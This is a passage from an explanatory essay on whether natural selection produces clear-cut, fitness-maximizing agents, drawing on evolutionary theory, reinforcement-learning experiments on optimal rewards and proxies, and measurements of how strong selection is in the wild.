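Hamilton's original result, the three-part goal that Lehmann and colleagues found, and the dispersal formula all depend on weak selection. So some of the best theoretical reasons to expect organisms with a simple as-if goal apply when competing types differ little in fitness, and extending them to large differences requires further assumptions. These results therefore don't help show mathematically that stronger selection produces cleaner maximizers. Grafen's links do not need weak selection, but they hold whether or not a population ever approaches an optimum.

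Average fitness falls in the helping game whether helpers lose a whole offspring or a hundredth of one, though it falls faster when the loss is larger. The sickle-cell population also settles with many people lacking the best phenotype, whatever the size of the fitness differences, and cheating genes that spread while harming the organism have the same effect. Harsher selection produces the odd behaviour in the matching example, where always picking A is best if mistakes are mild, but organisms should sometimes pick the less likely option if mistakes are nearly fatal. These results favour the structural explanation of why organisms don't maximize their own offspring. They are much weaker evidence about whether selection produces clear-cut agents, since a population in which nobody ever helps behaves quite consistently.

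Theorists call selection "weak" when the types competing at a given time differ only slightly in fitness, whereas the limited-selection explanation is about how much selection has achieved in total. A long series of tiny advantages can add up to a great deal of adaptation, and results for weak selection describe such series. A defender of the limited-selection explanation can therefore accept these results and add Hammerstein's argument that a population reaches its final stop if it has enough time, enough useful mutations and a steady environment. This argument predicts that organisms become better at maximizing as selection continues, as the limited-selection explanation requires. It does not predict that conflicts between organisms go away, because nobody helps at the final stop of the helping game.

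All these arguments concern organisms in the environment where selection acted. Suppose that matchers from a place where everyone shares the same weather move to one where each faces separate risks. If they keep picking A 75% of the time, they will have fewer offspring than they could. If they switch to always picking A, they are pursuing something more general than a fixed habit. The models can't predict which they would do, because that depends on the internal process by which they choose, which the models leave out.

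## Why selection would give organisms goals other than fitness

The simplest way for an animal to be a fitness-maximizer would be to want as many descendants as possible and be intelligent enough to work out how to have them. Tooby, Cosmides and the anthropologist Donald Symons have argued that no animal could work this way, because "maximize your fitness" is probably an instruction no computational system could carry out. Economists and computer scientists have since built models in which an organism could have this goal but usually leaves more descendants if it has other goals.

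### Whether fitness could be a goal

An animal can learn to pursue a goal only if it can tell whether its actions bring the goal closer. An action's effects on fitness often appear too late for this. An animal that chooses a poor mate may die before its grandchildren fail to breed. The effects are also hard to separate from luck. Suppose one food raises an infant's chance of survival from 50% to 52%. By the usual standards of a medical trial, a mother would need to watch about 9,800 infants raised on each food to detect the difference. But a gene that made mothers prefer the better food would give its carriers 4% more surviving offspring. In a simple model where offspring copy their parent, the gene would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 234 generations, without any mother knowing why she preferred that food.

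*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an online essay, describes a business whose owner makes millions or billions of decisions and gets no feedback except whether the business goes bankrupt. That outcome might be due to the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a distant war, so nobody could work out from it which decisions were good. Evolution gets around this problem by trying many variants, and the good decisions tend to end up among the survivors. This is slow and wasteful, but it selects on fitness itself. A brain learns far faster, from signals such as pain and pleasure, but these only stand in for reproduction and can mislead. Something an organism pursues because it was correlated with fitness in the past is called a proxy.

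No single signal could mark success in every activity. A full stomach is a sign that foraging has gone well, but not that a mate is healthy or a child is safe. This is one reason Tooby and Cosmides expect the mind to contain many separate mechanisms. Even an animal that knew what to aim for would have too many options to compare. If it could do ten different things at each step, it would have ten billion possible ten-step plans, and checking them all at a million per second would take nearly three hours.

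These difficulties show that pursuing fitness directly would be demanding and inaccurate, but not that it would be impossible. A chess program can't check every continuation of a game either, but it still aims at checkmate, using rough estimates to choose between the moves it has time to examine. An animal could likewise aim at fitness using rules of thumb about food and mates. It would need many mechanisms to recognize progress in different activities, but they could all serve one goal.

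A bigger obstacle is that no ancestor had the concept needed to pursue inclusive fitness, which Hamilton described only in 1964. Selection might have got round this by making an animal want descendants and be born believing that sugar led to them. As long as the belief was true, this animal would eat the same things as one that simply liked sugar, but it would need extra brain tissue to reason from its goal to the food. The extra reasoning would help only if the surroundings changed and the animal could find out that its belief had become false. So the argument of Symons and of Tooby and Cosmides is stronger if it rests on the extra brain tissue than if it rests on missing knowledge, and its strength depends on how much an animal can learn in one lifetime.

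### Biologists who treat organisms as seeking fitness

Some researchers have described organisms as striving for fitness in whatever conditions they meet. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, cite the zoologist Richard Alexander, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar and many others as examples, though they add that nearly every evolutionary researcher talks this way at times. Dunbar suggested that a species' varied social systems all come from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different surroundings. Austin Hughes argued that a biological explanation of widespread behaviour must show what the behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now.

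The best evidence for this position is human flexibility. People raise children in deserts, on Arctic coasts and in cities, and selection seems unlikely to have produced a separate mechanism for each. A general rule about rearing offspring would explain this flexibility with far fewer mechanisms.

Tooby and Cosmides reply that a match between behaviour and present conditions itself needs an explanation. The coastlines of Africa and the Americas match, but geologists understood why only when they had the theory of moving plates. Selection acting today can shape only future organisms, so behaviour suits present conditions either by coincidence or because it comes from adaptations to past conditions and the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those adaptations. They think people miss this because evolution works by feedback and so looks a little like an animal pursuing a goal,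 which makes it easy to attribute evolution's apparent goal to the animal.

They apply the same reasoning to planning, which seems the best candidate for a general ability. To plan, a person has to sort a new situation into a category, such as a threat or a chance to win an ally, and they argue that selection built these categories around situations that recurred among our ancestors. They see emotions as part of this process, because an emotion switches the whole organism into a mode that suited that kind of situation in the past. A person can therefore solve a new problem by reasoning, but will do so in pursuit of aims that selection shaped in ancestral conditions.

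This reply works against anyone who thinks organisms literally try to maximize fitness because evolution favours it. But Tooby and Cosmides probably make their opponents sound cruder than they were. The anthropologist Paul Turke, for instance, tried to combine the two approaches, though Tooby and Cosmides thought he ended up closer to the other side. They also accept that imagining organisms as fitness-maximizers can help researchers think of hypotheses. The predictions of the two positions differ clearly only in new conditions, where a general rule about offspring would keep producing adaptive behaviour and old mechanisms would do so only by luck.

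### An internal estimate of fitness

In J. H. van Hateren's theory, an organism has no goal of maximizing fitness in its mind, but its body contains an estimate of its own fitness, and this estimate controls how much the organism changes. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (van Hateren, 2015) defines true fitness as the rate at which an organism can expect to reproduce at a given moment. This rate falls during a famine and recovers afterwards. The estimate depends on many indicators, such as nutrients, harmful substances and the state of the body. It is probably not located in any one place or equal to any one measurable quantity.

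The organism should vary little when the estimate is high, because things are going well and will probably continue to. When the estimate is low, it should vary more, both in its behaviour and in what it passes on to its offspring. Most of the changes will make things worse, but the few good ones can outweigh them because their benefits compound over generations. Suppose that 1,024 organisms leave half an offspring each on average. After ten generations one is left. Now suppose that they all change at random, and that nine tenths die at once but the rest leave 1.5 offspring each on average. After ten generations there are about 5,900. In van Hateren's simulations, populations that adjust their variability in this way outcompete populations whose variability is fixed.

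Selection should push the estimate towards true fitness, because the mechanism works better when the estimate is more accurate. But a more accurate estimate also takes more resources to make, so selection should stop improving it when using those resources would lower fitness more than the added accuracy would raise it. Van Hateren thinks that this loop gives organisms real goals and an elementary form of agency. The loop governs only behaviour whose consequences the organism can't foresee, since the organism can automatically carry out strategies that are known to work.

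The theory shows how a body could respond to its own prospects without any concept of fitness. But it is hard to test, because an estimate spread through the whole body is hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The bacterium *E. coli* behaves roughly as the theory requires. It keeps swimming in one direction while a food chemical becomes more concentrated, and turns at random more often when the concentration falls. But it also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest. The simpler description of this is that the bacterium follows certain chemicals, as an adaptation-executor would, though one can also call it a mistaken estimate of fitness.

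### Economists' models of evolved preferences

Arthur Robson (2001) argues in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* that selection gives animals preferences, rather than a fixed response to each situation, because they face new choices. If animals only faced the same few choices, selection could fix the best response to each. An animal that meets new gambles does better if it has a built-in value for each outcome, reflecting the average number of offspring that outcome brings, and learns the odds for itself.

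The saving can be very large. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, such as finding a root or meeting a snake, and the chance of each is a multiple of 10%. There are then 92,378 possible gambles and about 4.3 billion pairs of them. An animal with a fixed choice for each pair would need about 4.3 billion instructions, whereas one that values outcomes needs only ten numbers and the ability to learn odds and calculate averages.

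If selection gave an animal fixed values for ten outcomes, the animal could choose consistently even between gambles on those outcomes that none of its ancestors ever met. This is one of the better reasons to expect selection to produce clear-cut agents. But it only covers outcomes that the ancestors encountered. Selection could not have set a value for ice cream, so an animal has to value it by its resemblance to older foods.

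*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, quotes Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), who concluded that what an organism should value depends on how well it understands the world. An organism that perfectly understands causes and probabilities does strictly better by valuing only its expected number of descendants than by also valuing things like food and sex. If its understanding is imperfect, it gains an advantage by valuing those intermediate things directly.

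Suppose that nine in ten sweet fruits each add 0.01 to an animal's expected number of descendants when eaten, and the tenth is poisonous and subtracts 0.05.

| Animal | Which fruits it eats | Average gain per fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each fruit's effect, values only descendants | The nine good ones | 0.009 |
| Cannot tell the effects, likes sweetness | All ten | 0.004 |
| Cannot tell the effects, values only descendants | None | 0 |
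| Knows each fruit's effect, likes sweetness strongly | All ten | 0.004 |

An animal that doesn't know how foods will affect it benefits from liking sweetness, because selection on its ancestors has built into that liking information it could not gather itself. If an animal does know the effects, the same liking is a handicap when it is strong enough to make the animal eat sweet fruit it knows is poisonous. A weaker liking would do no harm, so selection would not act against it.

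Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, assume that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and that a person can't notice very small differences in it. Selection then has to spread a limited range of feeling over everything that might happen. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 10, that a person notices differences of one point, and that a harvest may be anything up to 1,000 kilograms. If each point stands for 100 kilograms, a farmer won't feel any difference between a method that yields 520 and one that yields 560. If the scale covers only 500 to 600 kilograms, the difference is four points. But if the farmer moves to better land that yields 800 or more, every harvest will score 10 unless the scale moves up too. Rayo and Becker conclude that happiness should depend on how a person's success compares with a benchmark, set partly by their own past success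 and that of their peers, because both indicate what is achievable.

This result matters more than the other two for whether selection produces clear-cut agents. A farmer whose scale of feeling shifts will not trade harvests against sleep at a fixed rate. Forty more kilograms might be worth an hour's sleep on poor land but nothing on land where every harvest already feels perfect, until the scale adjusts. In this model, the rates shift because feeling has limited range and precision, so they would shift even under the strongest possible selection.

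### A world with worms in it

Computer scientists have tested similar ideas by simulating organisms and searching for the goals that serve them best. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. Usually the reward that guides the program is also the score by which its designer judges it. Singh and colleagues separated the two. In their experiments a fitness function scores each simulated life, while a reward function guides the agent during that life. The best reward function is

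r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life spent learning from reward r in an environment drawn at random, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many such lives. The agent never receives F itself unless the search happens to choose a reward equal to it. Since fitness is always among the candidates, the best reward can't do worse than fitness, and the experiments are of interest because they show when other rewards do better and by how much.

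In one environment, a bird looks for worms in a grid of three rows and three columns. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and the bird can change rows only in the left-hand column. There is always one worm, at the right-hand end of a corridor, and the bird sees it only when standing on it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

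An ideal bird would remember which corridors it had searched since its last meal. Suppose it has just eaten at the end of the top corridor. It should try the middle one first, which takes five moves. If the worm is there, the bird eats it on the sixth step. Otherwise it reaches the bottom corridor in five more moves and eats on the eleventh step. The average is 8.5 steps, as it is for a bird that starts at the bottom. A bird that starts in the middle needs 6 or 12 steps, which averages 9. Each corridor is equally likely to be the starting point, so the ideal bird eats one worm every 8.67 steps, or about 1,154 in 10,000 steps.

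The simulated bird has no such memory. It builds a model of its world from experience and can plan any distance ahead, but it assumes that only what it sees at the moment matters. If its only reward is for eating, it expects food where it has found food before. Worms never reappear where the bird last ate until it has eaten somewhere else, so it gets stuck.

Singh and colleagues gave the bird a second possible reward, for doing something it has not done recently. If c is the number of steps since the bird last took a particular action in a particular place, this reward is 1 − 1/c. It is 0 for repeating the action at once and 0.95 after 20 steps. The best weights they found in their search were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same world for 200,000 steps and added a bird that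 keeps track of where it has looked.

| Bird | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Moves at random | 60.5 | 60 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | not run | 1,153 |

The score of the bird that keeps track matches the calculation above. The bird with the best reward cares almost seven times as much about doing something different as about eating, and it eats about 376 times as many worms as the bird that cares only about eating. The bird that moves at random also does far better than the bird that cares only about eating, so having exactly the right goal with a poor model of the world can be worse than having no goal.

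The search for a reward was nearly exhaustive and each candidate's fitness was an average over many lives, so the mismatch between goal and fitness cannot be due to weak or noisy selection. The mismatch also goes away when the bird has a better memory, so it doesn't support the structural explanation. Goals other than fitness are the better design for an organism with certain limits. A taste for ice cream is therefore poor evidence about how strong selection on humans was.

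### Rewards that fit a lifetime

Lifespan is one such limit. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a grid of 36 squares with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 points and a fish 1. The agent can eat a worm on the spot, but to catch a fish it has to carry a worm past barriers to the other corner without eating it, then go back for another worm. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifespan tested, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

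An agent with the best reward gets almost all its points from worms if it lives for up to 25,000 steps, and almost all of them from fish if it lives for 26,000 or more. A rough calculation shows why the change comes at about that point. An agent that eats a worm at every step earns 0.04 points a step. An agent that fishes takes about 12,000 steps to learn how. Even without the barriers, each fish takes at least 12 steps: five there, five back, one to pick up the worm and one to eat. If a fish takes 13.5 steps in practice and the agent earns nothing while it learns, the totals are as follows.

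| Length of life | Points from worms | Points from fishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 400 | 0 |
| 20,000 steps | 800 | 593 |
| 26,000 steps | 1,040 | 1,037 |
| 50,000 steps | 2,000 | 2,815 |

The designer always values a fish at 25 times a worm. Sorg found that the best reward for the agent may rank outcomes differently than the designer does, because an agent that will not live long enough to learn to fish is better off not trying. To check that the advantage did not come from a change of scale, Sorg also added constants to the designer's reward and kept the best version for each length of life. The separately chosen reward did better at every length, by a little for short lives and by about 450 points for lives longer than 40,000 steps.

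Singh and colleagues obtained a reward for something like play in the same way. Food in their second world is inside two boxes, and it escapes unless the agent opens a closed box and eats on the next step. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalizes hunger less when a box is half open (−0.01, compared with −0.05 otherwise). An agent with this reward opens boxes for half its life with no benefit, then starts eating almost as soon as food appears. It also moves back and forth between the boxes, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating waits beside one until it closes. Moving is the better strategy because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and reaching the other box takes fewer.

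Such rewards could easily fail in a slightly different world, but some still work. Sorg and colleagues built a grid with a dark room in which the agent can't tell squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating goes in and out of the room, expecting to come out on the far side, and eats about 138 worms per 10,000 steps. The best reward penalizes the agent for being in places that its model predicts badly, so it walks round the room and eats about 895. In a second world the obstacle is a large fan, which the agent's model gets wrong for a different reason. There an agent with the reward found for the dark room eats about 782 worms, compared with 806 with the reward found for the fan and 335 with the reward for eating alone. The penalty, which Sorg compares to anxiety, carries over because it compensates for a weakness that the agent has in both worlds.

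### What happens when the limits relax

Sorg and colleagues also returned to the three corridors, this time letting the bird see the worm, and directly varied how many steps ahead it could plan. In the worst case the bird has to move six times and then eat, and it receives its reward on the following step, so it needs to look eight steps ahead. A bird that plans only three steps ahead finds all its options equal whenever the worm is further away than that, so it moves at random.

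They searched again for the best reward at each planning depth from 0 to 9. A reward for varied actions helped at the intermediate depths, sometimes by at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. From depth 8 onwards, rewarding only eating was optimal. They conjecture that, in general, an unbounded agent never gains from having a goal different from its designer's. This is close to true by definition, because they define an unbounded agent as one chosen from all possible ways of behaving. They do not prove that the advantage of other goals shrinks steadily as an agent's limits relax.

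Their own results suggest that the advantage of a separate goal is greatest at some middle level of ability and goes to zero at both ends. A bird that can't plan at all moves at random whatever its reward, so a separate goal is no use to it. A lineage becoming more intelligent from a low starting point might therefore need more proxies for a long time before it needed fewer.

Removing one limit may also make little difference if others remain. In another experiment, the agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip passes a certain height, and the designer's reward penalizes the time taken. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for height and varied how finely the agent could distinguish positions of the arm. The added reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the agent could not use it. A finer view of the arm did not fix the agent's imperfect method of learning.

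For a real animal, the equivalent of planning eight steps ahead would be foreseeing how its actions affect the survival and breeding of its descendants. By this standard, even an intelligent, long-lived animal is probably far from the point at which fitness becomes the best goal. In the models, goals come to match fitness only when foresight and knowledge are good enough for the whole problem, and an animal may become much more intelligent and still fall well short of that.

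The prediction also requires that selection keeps adjusting the goals as abilities grow. Otherwise the result can be proxy failure, in which an agent pursues an approximation of some target and its behaviour drifts away from the target. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, cite an argument by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that pursuing a proxy too efficiently is not just useless but harmful. Suppose that eating s units of sugar a day adds 10s − s² to an animal's fitness, and that the animal simply wants as much sugar as possible. If it can find only three units, it gains 21. If it learns to find five, it gains 25, the maximum. If it learns to find nine, it gains only 9, even though its goal is the same and it has become better at pursuing it. Sorg and colleagues avoided this outcome by searching for a new reward at each planning depth,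 but an animal that becomes more capable within a few generations still has its old goals.

### Whether goals become fewer and clearer

Greater ability might also make an animal's goals fewer or more consistent. The experiment on planning depth gives some support to the idea that they become fewer, since the best reward has two parts below depth 8 and needs only one from depth 8 onwards. But the second part doesn't have to disappear. If the bird kept a very small reward for varied actions, it would still take the shortest route to the worm and eat just as many. Selection would remove the extra goal only if it did some harm or took resources to maintain, so an animal could keep old goals long after it stopped needing them.

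These experiments provide little evidence about whether selection makes agents more consistent, because every agent in them already has a single goal. Each has one fixed reward function and tries to collect as much of that reward as it can, apart from occasional random moves that help it learn. The searches varied the reward function but not how consistently agents pursued it. To test whether selection turns a collection of separate drives into one goal, the researchers would have had to include agents with separate drives among the candidates.

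*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a world in which fitness depends only on eating, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, so it has to keep going to drink. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that did better than the best function rewarding only eating also penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. With a much larger penalty, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

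The best function they found assigns these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row makes sense, but the bottom row gives a fed agent a higher reward for being thirsty. Singh and colleagues leave the fed states out of their analysis because the agent is rarely in them. The oddity is also harmless in this world because the agent never gets to choose between the two fed states. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and then has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty on the next step whatever it does, so eating is worth 0.55 on average. In a world where it could choose, it would have some reason to make itself thirsty after meals. It is a clear-cut agent, with a stable goal and consistent choices, but watching it in its original world would not have been enough to predict that it would do this.

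Kurth-Nelson and colleagues think having many goals is an advantage in itself. They describe separate circuits for feeding, drinking, mating and other needs in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and another region, the striatum, that settles conflicts between goals. Each goal is a proxy for fitness, and they argue that the goals together approximate fitness better when they are in balance than when the animal pursues one to excess, as in addiction. The sugar example fits this, since an animal that also wanted sleep and company would stop eating sooner. Their article is a short commentary and reports no experiment of its own on this point.

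If they are right, we should not expect an animal limited to proxies to have fewer of them as it becomes more capable, because the more efficiently it pursues one, the more it needs the others to keep that pursuit in check. Such an animal could still be a crisp agent, but not if different proxies won out in different situations. The farmer with the moving scale shows that selection could favour shifting rates when feelings have a limited range, and Robson's argument shows that it could favour fixed values when animals keep meeting new gambles. To tell which pressure has been stronger in real animals, we have to look at how they choose.

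## How strong natural selection has been

Animals can show what strong selection produces only if natural selection has been strong. It has had a long time to work, but people who call it strong may mean that it discards a large share of every generation, that it has built up a great deal of information in genomes, that even tiny differences in fitness affect which genes spread, or that it acts directly on behaviour. Selection can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. For example, a fish that lays a million eggs loses nearly all of them, but if currents and predators take the eggs at random, the survivors carry much the same genes as the dead, and selection has almost no effect.

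### How much a generation can add

One way to measure what selection achieves is to count bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose half the animals in a population carry version A of a gene, half carry version B, and every animal with B dies before breeding. Before the deaths, a biologist had to ask one yes-or-no question to learn which version an animal carried. Afterwards the answer is always A, so selection has added one bit. If the deaths had been unrelated to the gene, both versions would still be about equally common and selection would have added nothing.

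A new mutation starts out rare, so it needs more than one such generation to spread through the population. Suppose that one animal in 1,024 carries a better version, and that half of the animals die in every generation, none of them carriers. The better version's share doubles each generation and reaches the whole population after ten generations, a gain of ten bits. More deaths allow faster gains. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive, a version's share can grow at most eightfold in one generation, a limit of three bits (8 = 2³).

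According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura was one of the first to treat selection as a way of gathering information, in a calculation he published in 1961. Yudkowsky popularized the idea of a speed limit on selection in a 2007 essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. At one bit per generation, selection has added to the human lineage at most 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a 5,000-word article. Those bits would have to account for every adaptation that humans have and their common ancestor with chimpanzees lacked.

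### Why the limit may be much higher

David MacKay showed in 1999 that a population that reproduces sexually can gain information much faster than one that reproduces asexually. Suppose that 10,000 genes each have a good and a bad version, equally common, and that an animal carries one copy of each gene. The average animal has 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. If the half with the fewest good versions dies, the survivors have about 5,040 on average. Mating then reshuffles their genes and restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much.

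In a sexual population, selection improves thousands of genes at once, so a large population could acquire almost all the good versions in a few hundred generations, rather than the 10,000 it would need at one bit per generation. Without sex, the initial variation soon runs out and only new mutations can replace it, so the limit of about one bit per generation applies.

Copying errors also limit how much information selection can maintain. On the older theory, if each DNA base has a probability μ of changing in a generation, selection can maintain only about 1/μ bases. An addendum to Yudkowsky's essay reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction did not fit the essay's limits. When the programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation, the amount of information maintained grew with 1/μ². Halving the error rate would then quadruple the information instead of doubling it.

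Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit on the gain in information per generation:

ΔD ≤ kNC

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. It is the sum over all genotypes of x × w × log₂w, where x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its number of offspring relative to the average. When half the population dies because of one gene, the survivors have w = 2, so C is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. Kimura's limit was in effect C itself, so the new limit is higher by a factor of at least N.

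Selection approaches the higher limit only when it is weak. Drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next, eventually spreads some versions of genes through the whole population even without selection, and weak selection just makes the better versions more likely to be among them. This requires very little variation in fitness, whereas strong selection spreads a version quickly and requires far more variation for each bit. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, where each good version raised fitness by 1%. With C at only 0.0012, selection maintained 88 bits, which is equivalent to good versions at about 67% of the genes instead of the 50% expected by chance.

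They also gave a human-sized example with N at about 10,000 and C at 0.03, which makes the limit 600 bits per generation. The last row of this table applies that limit to the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees.

| Assumptions | Most that selection could add |
|---|---|
| Older limit, C = 0.03 | 0.9 kilobytes |
| Older limit, C = 1 | 30 kilobytes |
| New limit, C = 0.03, N = 10,000, k = 2 | 18 megabytes |

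The true figure is probably well below 18 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues give an example in which selection adds information equal to a tenth of the human genome's capacity over a million generations, but they think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and some was later reversed. Still, 30 kilobytes is not a safe upper limit, so it is poor evidence that evolution had too little capacity to produce clear-cut agents.

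A clear goal also probably wouldn't take up much capacity. The animal in Robson's argument chooses consistently between gambles because it has a fixed value for each of ten outcomes. Ten values, each accurate to one part in a thousand, take about 100 bits, a small part of even 0.9 kilobytes. Specifying the brain tissue that compares options by those values would take many more bits, but nobody knows how many.

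### The smallest difference that matters

Drift is larger in small populations, just as ten coin tosses often stray further from half heads than ten thousand do. Biologists describe its size by the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. An online essay, *Fruit of Preterition*, gives the usual rule that selection can reliably favour a version of a gene with fitness advantage s only if

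s × Nₑ ≥ 1

With Nₑ at 10,000, as in the human example above, the smallest such advantage is 0.01%, or one extra surviving child for every 10,000. Selection becomes more effective gradually around this threshold. If two versions start out equally common, the better one's chance of replacing the other is about 1/(1 + e^(−sNₑ)).

| Fitness advantage | s × Nₑ | Chance that the better version wins |
|---|---|---|
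| 0.1% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 73% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 52% |

Over fifty years, 0.01% of a person's time is about 44 hours. If wasted time lowers fitness in proportion, a gene that made people waste an hour a year on inconsistent choices would be close to the threshold, and selection would usually remove one that made them waste ten. Drift therefore can't easily explain inconsistencies that seriously harm those who have them, if a single mutation could fix them.

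Selection on each mutation is weaker if removing an inconsistency requires many of them. Suppose that an inconsistency wastes 44 hours in a lifetime and that 100 separate mutations would each remove a hundredth of it. For each mutation, s × Nₑ is only 0.01, so the population would end up with hardly more of the 100 than it would by chance. Weak selection on many genes can still achieve a lot, as it did in the simulation with 1,000 genes, but s × Nₑ was 0.4 in that simulation.

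*Fruit of Preterition* applies the same rule to conflict inside an organism. Suppose that a part of the organism, such as its mitochondria, gains an advantage s from a mutation that costs the whole organism r × s. The mutation can evolve and persist if

1/N(part) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N(whole))

where the two Ns are effective population sizes. If r is 1 and the sizes are a million and 10,000, the mutation can persist when s is between 0.0001% and 0.01%. The essay proposes that such leftover conflict is useful to a lineage because it supplies variation for selection to act on. That is speculative, and the formula comes from a toy model. But the formula does show that the "parliament of the genes" need not suppress every selfish gene.

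Larger animals also tend to have smaller populations. The threshold is 10,000 times lower in a species with an effective population of 100 million than in one with 10,000. So the animals with the largest brains, which are the most relevant to general agency, have often evolved under some of the least precise selection.

### What biologists have measured in the wild

Field biologists measure selection by comparing a trait with survival or reproduction. A selection gradient is the change in relative fitness that goes with a change of one standard deviation in the trait, holding other measured traits constant. *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 studies of 62 species. The median size of the gradient was 0.16, so an individual one standard deviation from the average in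 the favored direction typically had 16% more offspring or a 16% better chance of survival.

Selection that strong should change animals quickly. The median selection differential, which includes the effects of correlated traits, was 0.13. Multiplying it by a typical heritability of 0.3 gives an expected change of 0.039 standard deviations per generation. One standard deviation of human height is about 7 centimetres, so at that rate average height would increase by 2.7 metres in 1,000 generations. Populations don't keep changing that fast for long, so either the measured values are too high or something regularly cancels the effect of selection.

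Kingsolver and Diamond (2011), in *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations*, looked for the cause in an enlarged collection of 4,651 estimates from 143 studies. In 57% of the cases with two measures of fitness, selection favoured the same direction on both, rather than, for example, favouring a trait for survival and opposing it for fertility. Selection often changed direction from one period to the next, but in most studies this had little effect on total selection. They also found little sign that selection usually keeps traits near an intermediate optimum.

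Some of the estimates must be too large. Ignoring the sign of a gradient makes random error look like selection, and 62% of the estimates came without a standard error. Selection through survival had a median size of 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the 2% of estimates that used a fuller measure of fitness. Only 1% of the estimates concerned behaviour or physiology, so the collection provides a good deal of evidence about body size and the timing of breeding but almost none about how animals choose.

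A trait can also be associated with fitness when the genes that affect it are not. For instance, animals that happen to find more food may be both heavier and more fertile, but their offspring don't inherit that luck. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017), in *Bigger Is Fitter?*, studied a wild rodent population that was evolving towards lower body mass even though heavier animals had higher fitness.

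Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, avoided the problem of choosing traits by measuring fitness itself. They used records of 249,430 birds and mammals from 19 wild populations of 15 species, which researchers had followed for 11 to 63 years. They counted the offspring each animal produced in its life, and included the many animals that died young and had none. They used family trees to estimate how much of the variation in this number was due to genes, after allowing for other causes such as shared mothers, birth year and inbreeding.

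The study estimated the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, which is the quantity in Fisher's theorem. The median was 0.10 and the average 0.185. By Fisher's theorem, a value of 0.10 means that selection would raise average fitness by 10% per generation if nothing else changed. About half of the populations showed clear evidence of such variance. These values are two to four times as high as earlier estimates, and they imply that a trait with a heritability of 0.3 could change by up to 0.24 standard deviations per generation.

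None of the 19 populations showed the growth that this rate would produce. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that harmful mutations, immigrants' genes or worsening environments cancelled the gains. Rivals that improve at the same time could also cancel them, as the helping game showed. Fast evolution can therefore leave animals no better off, because much of it only keeps them from declining.

Other studies found much less heritable variation in fitness. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, analysed 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns and estimated that genetic variance in lifetime fitness was effectively zero, though with great uncertainty. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, reported very low values for North American red squirrels. Theory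 predicts that strong selection uses up the variation it acts on, so a low value could mean either that selection has been ineffective or that it has already removed most of the worse gene variants.

Bonnet and colleagues also found that genes accounted for only about 3% of the total variation in lifetime offspring. The other 97% came from accidents, weather, maternal effects and other causes. So most of the variation in reproductive success that selection could in principle act on is not passed on genetically.

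When conditions change sharply, adaptation can still be fast. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists wild populations that adapted to metals in the soil, new predators, severe drought or herbicides within 5 to 20 generations. In these cases, a few inherited differences probably had a large effect on survival.

### When harsher selection favours luck

If luck accounts for most of the differences between individuals, discarding more individuals may not help the population adapt. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, modelled an asexual population in which each individual's visible value is its genetic value plus random noise. The individuals with the highest visible values reproduce, and their offspring inherit their genetic values with small random mutations.

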